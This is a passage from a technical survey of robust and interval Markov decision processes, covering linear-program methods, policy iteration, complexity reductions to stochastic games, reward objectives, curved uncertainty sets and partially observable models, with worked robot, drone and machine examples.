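- *x*(*s*) equals the total flow out of *s*.
- *l* · *x*(*s*) ≤ *f*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ *u* · *x*(*s*) for every next state *s*′.

Nature minimises the flow into the safe settled states. The third condition makes this a linear program. Nature chooses the probability *f*(*s*, *s*′)/*x*(*s*), which is a ratio of two unknowns, but multiplying its bounds by *x*(*s*) removes the division.

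Suppose the robot always takes the long route. The junction *s* is the only unsettled state, and three flows leave it: *f*₁ to the goal, *f*₂ to the trap and *f*₃ back to *s*. The conditions are

*x* = 1 + *f*₃ = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃,

0.5*x* ≤ *f*₁ ≤ 0.8*x*, 0.05*x* ≤ *f*₂ ≤ 0.2*x*, 0.1*x* ≤ *f*₃ ≤ 0.4*x*.

The smallest possible *f*₁ is 5/7, with *x* = 10/7, *f*₂ = 2/7 and *f*₃ = 3/7. Dividing the flows by *x* gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which is nature's worst vertex for the long route. So the program finds the right vertex among the six without listing them.

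The method works because nature chooses separately in every state. If the moves from two states depended on the same unknown probability, the ratios *f*/*x* in those states would have to be equal, which isn't a linear condition. Linked probabilities are therefore still as hard to handle as they were for parametric models.

Asadi and colleagues identify the settled states first, so their linear program also works when lower bounds are zero, unlike the one by Puggelli and colleagues.

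### From parity to safety

A parity condition depends on which colours recur forever, so the flow method doesn't apply to it directly. Asadi and colleagues turn it into a safety property by finding the set *W* of states in which nature can already make the controller fail with probability 1 by keeping the run in a suitable end component. The procedure is:

1. Find the maximal end components of the chain, assuming that nature chooses the probabilities so as to keep the run inside.
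2. If the highest colour in a component is odd, add the whole component to *W*. Nature can keep the run there and visit every state infinitely often.
3. If the highest colour is even, remove the states with that colour and repeat the procedure on the rest of the component.

With probability 1, a run that violates the parity condition ends up in an end component whose highest colour is odd. *W* contains every such component, so the worst-case probability of satisfying the condition equals the worst-case probability of never entering *W*, which the flow method computes.

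For the six-cell robot, the property "green infinitely often, red only finitely often" becomes a parity condition that gives colour 3 to the red cells, 2 to the green cell *q*₁ and 1 to the white cells. Suppose the robot goes right from *q*₀, left from *q*₂, down from *q*₁ and up from *q*₄. The two red cells are end components with an odd colour, so both belong to *W*. The third end component, {*q*₁, *q*₄}, has 2 as its highest colour. Removing *q*₁ leaves *q*₄, where nature can trap the robot by setting the probability of moving up to 0. The colour of *q*₄ is 1, which is odd, so it belongs to *W* too. The robot can't avoid *W* from *q*₀, since even *q*₁ leads directly to *q*₄, so the guaranteed probability of satisfying the property is 0.

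For "red infinitely often only if green infinitely often", suitable colours are 2 for green, 1 for red and 0 for white. The same third step now leaves *q*₄ with colour 0, which is even, so *q*₄ does not join *W* and only the red cells do. Nature can send the robot from *q*₀ to a red cell with probability at most 0.6, which gives the guarantee of 0.4 found earlier.

The whole computation takes polynomial time, as earlier methods did for interval Markov chains. Asadi and colleagues extend this result to all uncertainty sets that linear inequalities can describe, and build on it to handle models with a controller.

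### Two ways to improve a policy

Their algorithm for these models is a form of policy iteration. It starts with any positional policy for the controller, computes the policy's guaranteed values with the method above, and searches for an improvement.

The algorithm first tries a quantitative improvement. For each state and action, it computes the lowest average of the current values that nature can produce in one step. If this is higher than the state's current value, the controller switches to that action. If no state has such an action, the algorithm tries a qualitative improvement, which handles cases where the controller gains by staying among states of equal value.

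The four-state Büchi example from the drone section, where value iteration got stuck, needs a qualitative improvement. If the controller starts with action *b*, the accepting state *v*₂ has value 1/3. Action *a* looks no better, because nature can return the run to *v*₂ instead of letting it continue to *v*₁, which has value 2/3.

To find the improvement, the algorithm examines each group of states with the same value *r* below 1. In each group, it keeps only the actions whose one-step value is exactly *r*, and only the choices of nature that give those actions that value. It treats leaving the group as losing. Then it looks for states from which the controller can satisfy the parity condition with probability 1 in this restricted model.

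For *v*₂, the value *r* is 1/3. Nature can hold *a* to 1/3 only by returning to *v*₂ every time. The run then visits an accepting state infinitely often, so the controller wins the restricted model with probability 1 and switches to *a*. This raises the value of *v*₂ to 2/3.

The switch is always an improvement. If nature keeps to the choices in the restricted model, the controller wins with probability 1. If nature deviates, the run moves to states whose average value is above *r*. In the example, nature deviates by allowing a move to *v*₁.

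If the property is only to reach a goal, quantitative improvements are enough. Every state except the goal then has an odd colour, so the controller can never win by staying among states with a value below 1.

The algorithm stops when neither kind of improvement exists, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the policy is then optimal. Each round strictly improves the policy, so the number of rounds is at most the number of positional policies. The six-cell grid has 36 policies, but a model with 100 states and three actions per state has 3¹⁰⁰, so the running time may be exponential. The qualitative search also uses an earlier algorithm by the same group, which takes slightly more than polynomial time for parity conditions.

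The algorithm needs only polynomial space, because it stores one policy and its values and can reuse the memory for each linear program. A program that builds the vertex game may need exponential space just to store the game.

### Comparing the two approaches

Asadi and colleagues compared their algorithm with a program that builds the game and solves it by policy iteration. They wrote both in Python, ran them on a computer with 16 GB of memory and stopped each run after 120 seconds. They tested each model size with ten random seeds and increased the size until each program reached the time limit.

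They used two kinds of uncertainty sets around an estimated distribution. An L∞ set allows every probability to differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount, so it is an interval model with equal margins. An L₁ set limits the sum of the differences over all outcomes. Describing an L₁ set with inequalities in the probabilities alone can require exponentially many of them. Adding one variable per outcome for the size of its difference reduces this to about two inequalities per outcome, and the flow method works with this shorter description.

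The tests used three families of models:

- Garnet models are random. Each has *N* states with three actions in each, and an action has about √*N* possible outcomes. The properties are reaching a target and a parity condition with random colours.
- Inventory models describe a warehouse that holds up to *N* units. The controller orders stock before it knows the demand, which is between 0 and about √*N* units. Running out or overfilling the warehouse ends the run in failure. The properties are reaching a given stock level once and reaching it infinitely often.
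- Frozen Lake models are square grids where a move may slip sideways and a fifth of the cells are holes. A move has at most three outcomes. The only property is reaching the far corner.

The program that builds the game ran out of time at a few hundred states on Garnet and Inventory. The new algorithm solved models about ten times as large, up to roughly 1,200 states on Inventory, where an action has about 36 outcomes. At the largest sizes both could solve, the new algorithm was about 10 to 100 times faster. On Frozen Lake, building the game was about ten times faster than using the new algorithm and worked for grids with more than 10,000 cells. The two programs returned the same values on all benchmarks.

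The vertex counts explain the difference. In the L∞ version of Garnet, an action with *m* outcomes has a margin of 0.5/*m* around each estimate. If all the estimates were 1/*m*, an odd *m* would give exactly the intervals counted at the beginning of this section. The table shows what this would mean for whole models:

| Model | Outcomes per action | Vertices in the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- |
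| Garnet, 121 states | 11 | about 1 million |
| Garnet, 441 states | 21 | about 5.1 billion |
| Frozen Lake, 10,000 states | at most 3 | at most 240,000 |

The estimates in the benchmark are random, so the actual numbers for Garnet differ, but they also grow rapidly with the number of outcomes.

These results make it more doubtful that the game's size explains why an older program that builds it was so slow on frozen-lake models in the tests by Meggendorfer and colleagues. The evidence is indirect because that program computed long-run average rewards instead of reachability.

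Asadi and colleagues attribute their algorithm's slower times on Frozen Lake to the overhead of linear programming. With intervals, the greedy step can find nature's best choice for a single move without a linear program, so a version of the algorithm specialised for intervals might be faster. The experiments therefore show only that building the game beats this alternative when actions have few outcomes, not that it is the fastest method.

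An engineer can decide whether to build the game by counting the possible outcomes of each action. If no action has more than five, the game has at most 30 vertices for each state and action, and any solver for stochastic games can then solve it. With 20 or more outcomes, building the game is rarely practical unless most of the intervals are exact values or run from 0 to 1.

### From games back to interval MDPs

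Asadi and colleagues show that an algorithm that solves every interval MDP in polynomial time would also solve every stochastic parity game in polynomial time. They encode the minimiser's squares with intervals from 0 to 1, as Bahmani and colleagues do. A maximiser's square becomes a state with one action for each arrow, and a chance square becomes a state with one action and exact probabilities. Every state keeps the colour of its square. The resulting interval MDP is about as large as the game, and its worst-case probability is the game's value.

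According to Asadi and colleagues, the best known algorithms for stochastic parity games use randomisation and take subexponential time, which is less than exponential but more than polynomial. Even for parity games without chance squares, Zhong and Ye described the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a longstanding open problem in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (October 1, 2026).

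The translation also preserves reachability properties, so when nature is hostile, finding the best guarantee of reaching a goal is at least as hard in an interval MDP as in a stochastic game.

The difficulty comes from the controller and nature having opposite aims, more than from the number of vertices. Computing the worst case without a controller or the best case with one takes polynomial time, even though both can involve exponentially many vertices. However, the translation uses intervals from 0 to 1, so it produces unstable models and doesn't by itself show that stable interval MDPs are equally hard.

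### Discounted rewards

More is known when the objective is a discounted reward. The controller collects a reward at every step, and a reward after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In 1973, Satia and Lave studied the version of this problem in which nature is hostile.

In 2013, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that strategy iteration solves discounted stochastic games in polynomial time if the discount factor γ is fixed. In 2021, Behzadian, Petrik and Ho claimed without proof that the same followed for robust MDPs with L∞ sets. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that it doesn't, because the vertex game can have exponentially many actions.

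A direct proof shows that policy iteration for interval Markov decision processes is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. In each round, the algorithm computes nature's best reply to the controller's policy and then switches the controller to better actions.

Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. As long as the controller keeps its current action in the state where that action is furthest from optimal, the error can't fall below 1 − γ times its present size. The controller must therefore drop that action within about log(1 − γ)/log γ rounds, and it never returns to it in that state. This is about 22 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 458 for γ = 0.99. For a model with *n* states and *m* actions, the total number of rounds is at most proportional to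 *nm* log(1 − γ)/log γ.

The number of rounds nature needs is harder to bound because nature has so many vertices to choose from. The proof uses the fact that nearly all probabilities at a vertex equal an interval bound. It shows that the distance between nature's current choice and its optimal one, rounded to powers of two, can take only about *n* log *n* different values. Since this distance must keep halving, nature also reaches its best reply after polynomially many rounds. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind AI system for mathematics research, later proved a stronger version of the theorem behind this count.

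L∞ sets have the same margin for every outcome of an action, but an interval MDP can have a different interval for each. Zhong and Ye extend the strongly polynomial bound to arbitrary intervals and improve the bound for L∞ sets.

Zhong and Ye also solve the whole problem at a fixed γ with one large linear program, which encodes a finite sequence of policy iteration steps. This avoids the non-convex constraint that arises in the obvious formulation and limits the method of Puggelli and colleagues. The program's size is polynomial in the size of the model, and its solutions give the exact optimal value and all optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

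A strongly polynomial algorithm is less likely to come soon for general uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. Zhong and Ye show that models with such sets can encode any linear program, even at a fixed γ, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for all of them would solve a famous open problem about linear programming. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm does exist at a fixed γ. This algorithm takes the inequalities as input, whereas an earlier bound based on stochastic games assumed that the input listed every vertex of the uncertainty sets.

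All these polynomial bounds require a fixed γ. Suilen and Pérez also translate parity games into discounted robust MDPs, so a polynomial-time algorithm that takes γ as part of the input would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In such translations, γ must be extremely close to 1, because a parity condition depends on what happens forever and discounting gives little weight to the distant future. As γ approaches 1, the bound on the number of rounds grows without limit.

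## Rewards, curved uncertainty sets and hidden states

The vertex game also works when the controller wants to maximise a reward instead of a probability, as long as the rewards are adjusted for nature's extra moves. But if an uncertainty set has a curved boundary, nature has infinitely many moves and may have no best one. If the controller can't see the current state, an equivalent game still exists, but for many properties no algorithm can solve it.

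### Average reward per step

Suppose a machine yields a reward of 10 per step when it runs fast and 8 when it runs slowly. After a fast step it breaks down with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and after a slow step with probability between 0.05 and 0.1. A broken machine yields no reward, and a mechanic repairs it with probability 0.5 in each step. The controller tries to maximize the long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average over the first *n* steps as *n* grows.

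In the long run, the machine breaks down as often as the mechanic repairs it, so if it breaks down with probability *b*, it works 0.5/(0.5 + *b*) of the time. Against a hostile nature, running slowly is better, since it earns about 6.67 per step and running fast earns 6.25. With a helpful nature, running fast earns 8.33 and running slowly only 7.27.

In the vertex game, each step of the model becomes two moves. If nature's moves earned nothing and the controller's moves kept their rewards, the worst-case average would be 3.33 instead of 6.67. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore double the rewards on the controller's moves, so in a slow step the controller's move earns 16 and nature's reply earns 0. Meggendorfer and colleagues instead give nature's reply the same reward as the controller's move, so both earn 8. Both versions give the correct average.

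Discounted rewards need a different correction, because the game would discount them twice for each step of the model. Replacing the discount factor γ with √γ fixes this, but √γ can be irrational, as it is for γ = 0.9, which is awkward for exact algorithms. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by discounting only on every other move.

### What carries over from games

Game theorists had proved by 1969 that both players in a finite stochastic game have optimal positional policies for the long-run average reward. The reduction extends this result to robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are polytopes, a case Goyal and Grand-Clément had already proved directly.

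The threshold problem for the average reward is therefore in both NP and coNP, with positional policies as certificates, as for parity conditions. However, Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the input lists every vertex, so for an interval MDP, their way of checking the controller's policy can take time exponential in the number of outcomes per action.

They also obtain a randomised algorithm whose expected running time for *n* states is about 2^√*n* times a polynomial, which again depends on the number of listed vertices. For 100 states, 2^√*n* is 1,024, whereas a controller with two actions per state has 2¹⁰⁰ positional policies.

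The practical algorithm, RPPI, relies on Blackwell optimality. Every finite stochastic game has positional policies that are optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and these policies are also optimal for the average reward. RPPI starts with a discount factor of 0.5 and solves the discounted game by policy iteration. It then checks whether the two resulting policies are best replies to each other for the average reward by solving two ordinary MDPs. If they aren't, it moves the discount factor halfway towards 1 and tries again.

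For the machine, the discounted rewards against a hostile nature, starting from a working machine, are:

| Discount factor | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.75 | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.875 | 54.5 | 55.4 |

At 0.5 and 0.75 the controller runs the machine fast, since a later breakdown matters little. The check fails because running it fast earns an average of 6.25, while the controller could get 6.67 against the same choices by nature. At 0.875 the controller switches to running it slowly, both MDPs give 6.67, and the algorithm stops.

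### Policy iteration against value iteration

Chatterjee and colleagues compared RPPI with RVI and RRVI, the two value iteration methods of Wang and colleagues, stopping each once its answer was within 0.001 of RPPI's. RVI also solves discounted problems with a rising discount factor, while RRVI works on the average reward directly.

On the frozen-lake grids, the reward increases towards the bottom right corner. Nature can raise the probability of slipping to one neighbouring cell by up to 0.2, which lowers the other probabilities equally. RVI can't handle holes that trap the agent, so the comparison replaces the holes with walls. The times are in seconds.

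| Grid | RPPI, walls | RVI, walls | RPPI, holes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 0.0 | 156.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 × 6 | 6.1 | 1,232.6 | 53.7 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.7 | 7,383.6 | 104.8 |
| 9 × 9 | 19.2 | 6,496.6 | 93.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 23.7 | timed out | 231.4 |

On the eight grid sizes that RVI finished, it took about 2,340 seconds on average, while RPPI took about 6. On the contamination models, where nature can replace part of each distribution, RPPI was also considerably faster than RVI, but RRVI was faster than both. RRVI is designed for models like these, which have a single long-run pattern and no fixed cycle.

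RPPI and RVI differ mainly in how they solve each discounted problem, so the running times on the lake grids show the advantage of policy iteration over value iteration. The game provides the proof that policy iteration gives the right answer. The game is easy to build for these grids because each move has few outcomes, but the later program by Meggendorfer and colleagues, which never builds the game, was even faster on them.

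### Uncertainty sets without corners

An engineer may want to limit the overall error of an estimated distribution, rather than the error of each probability. One way is to allow every distribution within a fixed Euclidean distance of the estimate. For three outcomes, this set is a disc. No point on its edge is an average of other points in the disc, so nature's choices can't be reduced to a finite list of vertices.

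Meggendorfer and colleagues handle such sets with an infinite-action game, in which nature has one move for every distribution in the uncertainty set. They prove that this game has the same value as the model for total reward and long-run average reward. The result holds for uncertainty sets of any shape, including those that are not convex or lack part of their boundary. They prove it by comparing runs, as for interval MDPs, and checking that nature's added moves leave the reward unchanged.

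No program can store such a game, but value iteration only needs nature's best move for the current values. For a disc, a formula gives the result. If *r* is the radius, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the values of the outcomes and *m* is their mean, the lowest average that nature can produce is

average under the estimate − *r* · √((*v*₁ − *m*)² + (*v*₂ − *m*)² + (*v*₃ − *m*)²),

as long as no probability in the disc reaches 0. Suppose the delivery robot's long route has estimated probabilities of 0.6 for the goal, 0.15 for the trap and 0.25 for returning to the junction, and the disc has radius 0.1. Repeated updates converge to a worst-case probability of about 0.703. Nature's best choice is roughly (0.541, 0.228, 0.231), a point on the edge of the disc.

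### When nature has no best move

A curved boundary can also leave nature without an optimal policy. In an example by Meggendorfer and colleagues, a run moves from its initial state to the goal with probability *p*, to a sink with probability *q* = *p*², and otherwise stays where it is. The controller has no choices, and nature chooses *p* to maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

If nature always uses the same *p* above 0, the run reaches the goal with probability *p*/(*p* + *p*²) = 1/(1 + *p*). This probability rises as *p* gets smaller, from 0.909 for *p* = 0.1 to 0.990 for *p* = 0.01. But if *p* is 0, the run never leaves the initial state and the probability drops to 0. The best-case probability of 1 is therefore a limit that nature can get arbitrarily close to but no policy reaches.

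Filling in the curve to make the set convex doesn't help, because averaging two points on the curve only makes *q* larger relative to *p*. A polytope avoids the problem. If it has a corner where *p* and *q* are both 0, the smallest ratio of *q* to *p* occurs along an entire edge from that corner, so nature can attain it by choosing any other point on the edge. The curve *q* = *p*² has slope 0 at the corner, so the ratio keeps falling toward the corner.

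The missing optimum also slows down computation. Value iteration from 0 still approaches 1, but the error after *n* updates is roughly 4/*n*, so it is still about 0.001 after 4,000 updates. A program that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶ per update would be off by about 0.002.

Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that both players have optimal positional policies if the uncertainty sets include their boundaries and nature can't change which outcomes are possible. It then makes no difference whether nature fixes its choices at the start. The proof works because the value changes continuously with the probabilities unless a transition appears or disappears, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum and a maximum. In the example, requiring *p* to be at least 0.001 gives nature an optimal choice, *p* = 0.001. With a disc, nature can't change which outcomes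 are possible if the radius is smaller than the smallest estimated probability.

The boundary matters when intervals are open, a case Sproston studied for interval Markov chains. If the robot's short route leads to the goal with a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.95, a hostile nature can approach 0.6 but not reach it. Adding the endpoints doesn't change the values here, because every transition still has positive probability at both endpoints.

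Curved sets cause less trouble for the controller. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), by Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, introduces a class of "definable" uncertainty sets that covers nearly all the shapes in use, including discs. For these sets, the controller has a positional policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, which is the property RPPI uses. The curve *q* = *p*² is definable, so the controller can have such a policy even when nature doesn't.

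### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the controller sees an observation instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. The controller's policy can depend on all the observations so far. A robust POMDP also has an uncertainty set for each state and action.

Suppose a drone has fault A or fault B, each with probability 1/2, and the controller sees only a warning light. With fault A, the flashes alternate between red and green, starting with red. With fault B, each flash is red with an unknown probability *p* between 0 and 1 and green otherwise. The light is dark between flashes, and with fault B the model returns to the same dark state each time. The controller can watch as many flashes as it likes before choosing a repair. The right repair leads to the goal and the wrong one to a trap.

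If *p* is fixed, the controller can watch ten flashes, then repair fault A if they alternate and fault B otherwise. Fault B produces ten alternating flashes with probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵, which is at most 1/1,024, so the controller succeeds with probability above 0.999. If nature can change *p* before every flash, it can make fault B produce the same pattern as fault A. The controller then cannot tell the faults apart and can guarantee a success probability of only 1/2. A controller that could see the state would succeed with certainty in both cases.

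*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* proves that fixed and changing probabilities can give different values in robust POMDPs, and that the order in which the players move can also matter. It also covers cases in between, and calls the rule for when nature's choices become permanent "stickiness". For example, a dented blade gives a drone an unknown but fixed probability of drifting, whereas wind makes that probability keep changing. If a city has yet to install monitors in its no-fly zones, the probability of detection can still vary at first and becomes fixed later.

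Each of these assumptions leads to a different partially observable stochastic game, so an engineer has to choose an assumption before building the game. For rewards over a fixed number of steps, the paper proves that the game has an equilibrium, so the robust POMDP has a well-defined value.

### Preserving the whole distribution of rewards

Most reductions to games preserve only the expected reward. In October 2026, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues proved a stronger equivalence between robust POMDPs and partially observable games in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, for a nature that can change its choices at every step. Their reductions are law-preserving, meaning that corresponding policies produce the same probability distribution of the reward, up to a fixed scaling factor. This holds for total reward over a fixed number of steps or an infinite run, discounted reward and long-run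 average reward.

The distribution matters to anyone who wants to avoid risk. Suppose one policy earns 10 for certain and another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are equal, but three common risk measures prefer the certain 10:

| Measure | How to compute it | Certain 10 | 0 or 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | average reward over all outcomes | 10 | 10 |
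| Mean-variance | expected value minus 0.01 times the variance | 10 | 9 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | average over the worst half of outcomes | 10 | 0 |
| Entropic risk | −10 · log of the expected value of e^(−reward/10) | 10 | 5.7 |

All four depend only on the distribution of the reward, so Latha and colleagues can translate each into the game and back. They assign each reward to nature's move and a reward of 0 to the controller's move, which halves the long-run average. Halving a reward divides its variance by four, so the weight on the variance must be twice as large in the game. Doubling the rewards, as Chatterjee and colleagues do, would avoid this correction. For discounted rewards, the game's discount factor is the square root of the model's, so 0.81 becomes 0.9, and their reduction covers only discount factors that are squares of rational numbers.

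The equivalence depends on what each player sees:

- The controller sees only its observation of the current state. The game repeats this observation on nature's square and never shows which vertex nature picked.
- Nature has its own observations, which may also hide the state, and chooses after the controller acts.
- Neither player's record of the past includes earlier actions, unless the observations reveal them.

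The original proof for interval MDPs relied on optimal positional policies. Hiding the vertices removes this requirement, because every controller policy in the game then corresponds to one in the model. The equivalence therefore also holds when the best policies need memory or randomisation.

Nature doesn't know the true state, but its policy gives a distribution for every state and action it might be facing, and the model uses the one for the actual state and action. Nature can therefore act differently in two states it can't tell apart, whereas a player in an ordinary partially observable game has to act the same way in both.

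For total and average reward, Latha and colleagues remove this advantage by replacing each of nature's moves with a series of questions, one for each state that looks the same as the true one. Nature answers all of them, but only the answer for the true state counts. If up to *k* states look alike, each step of the model takes 2*k* moves, so the average reward shrinks by a further factor of *k*.

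In the other direction, each of the minimiser's squares becomes a state in which the controller has a single dummy action and nature chooses any mixture of the minimiser's options. The next state has a hidden tag recording which option was drawn, because the reward may depend on it.

### What programs can compute when states are hidden

The equivalence also carries over undecidability results. For total reward over an infinite run and for long-run average reward, no algorithm can decide whether the controller can guarantee a given threshold under any of the four measures. This is already true of POMDPs with exact probabilities and a single observation, so neither the intervals nor the game causes the undecidability.

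For a fixed number of steps, the threshold problem is decidable under all four measures, although it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Discounted values can be approximated by ignoring late rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001. But no algorithm can decide in general whether the exact discounted value is above a threshold for expected value or conditional value-at-risk, and the problem is open for the other two measures.

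Latha and colleagues show that, when both players see the state, robust MDPs with total or average reward are at least as hard as stochastic games under all four measures. They believe these are the first hardness results for robust MDPs, but Asadi and colleagues had already encoded stochastic games as interval MDPs in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (August 2026). The results for the three risk measures are new.

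*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) considers four kinds of guarantee for omega-regular properties. The controller may have to satisfy the property on every possible run, with probability 1, with probability as close to 1 as desired, or with at least a given probability. A robot that keeps trying a door with a 50% chance of opening each time will get through with probability 1, but not on every possible run, because the door could stay shut forever.

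The drone with the warning light shows the difference between reaching probability 1 and approaching it. Suppose that under fault B each flash is red with probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A changing nature can no longer copy the pattern perfectly, since each flash fits it with probability at most 0.9. After watching 59 flashes, the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.999, and watching longer brings this probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability can't reach 1, because the controller has to choose a repair at some point, and fault B may have produced the pattern by chance until then.

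The table shows what is known when the controller can't see the state. "Decidable" means the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so algorithms exist but need exponential time in the worst case.

| Property | Every run | Probability 1 | As close to 1 as desired | At least a given probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid bad states | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Reach a target | decidable | decidable if nature sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
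| Visit a target infinitely often | decidable | decidable if nature sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit bad states only finitely often | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any omega-regular property | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

As with the average reward, these results assume that the input lists every vertex.
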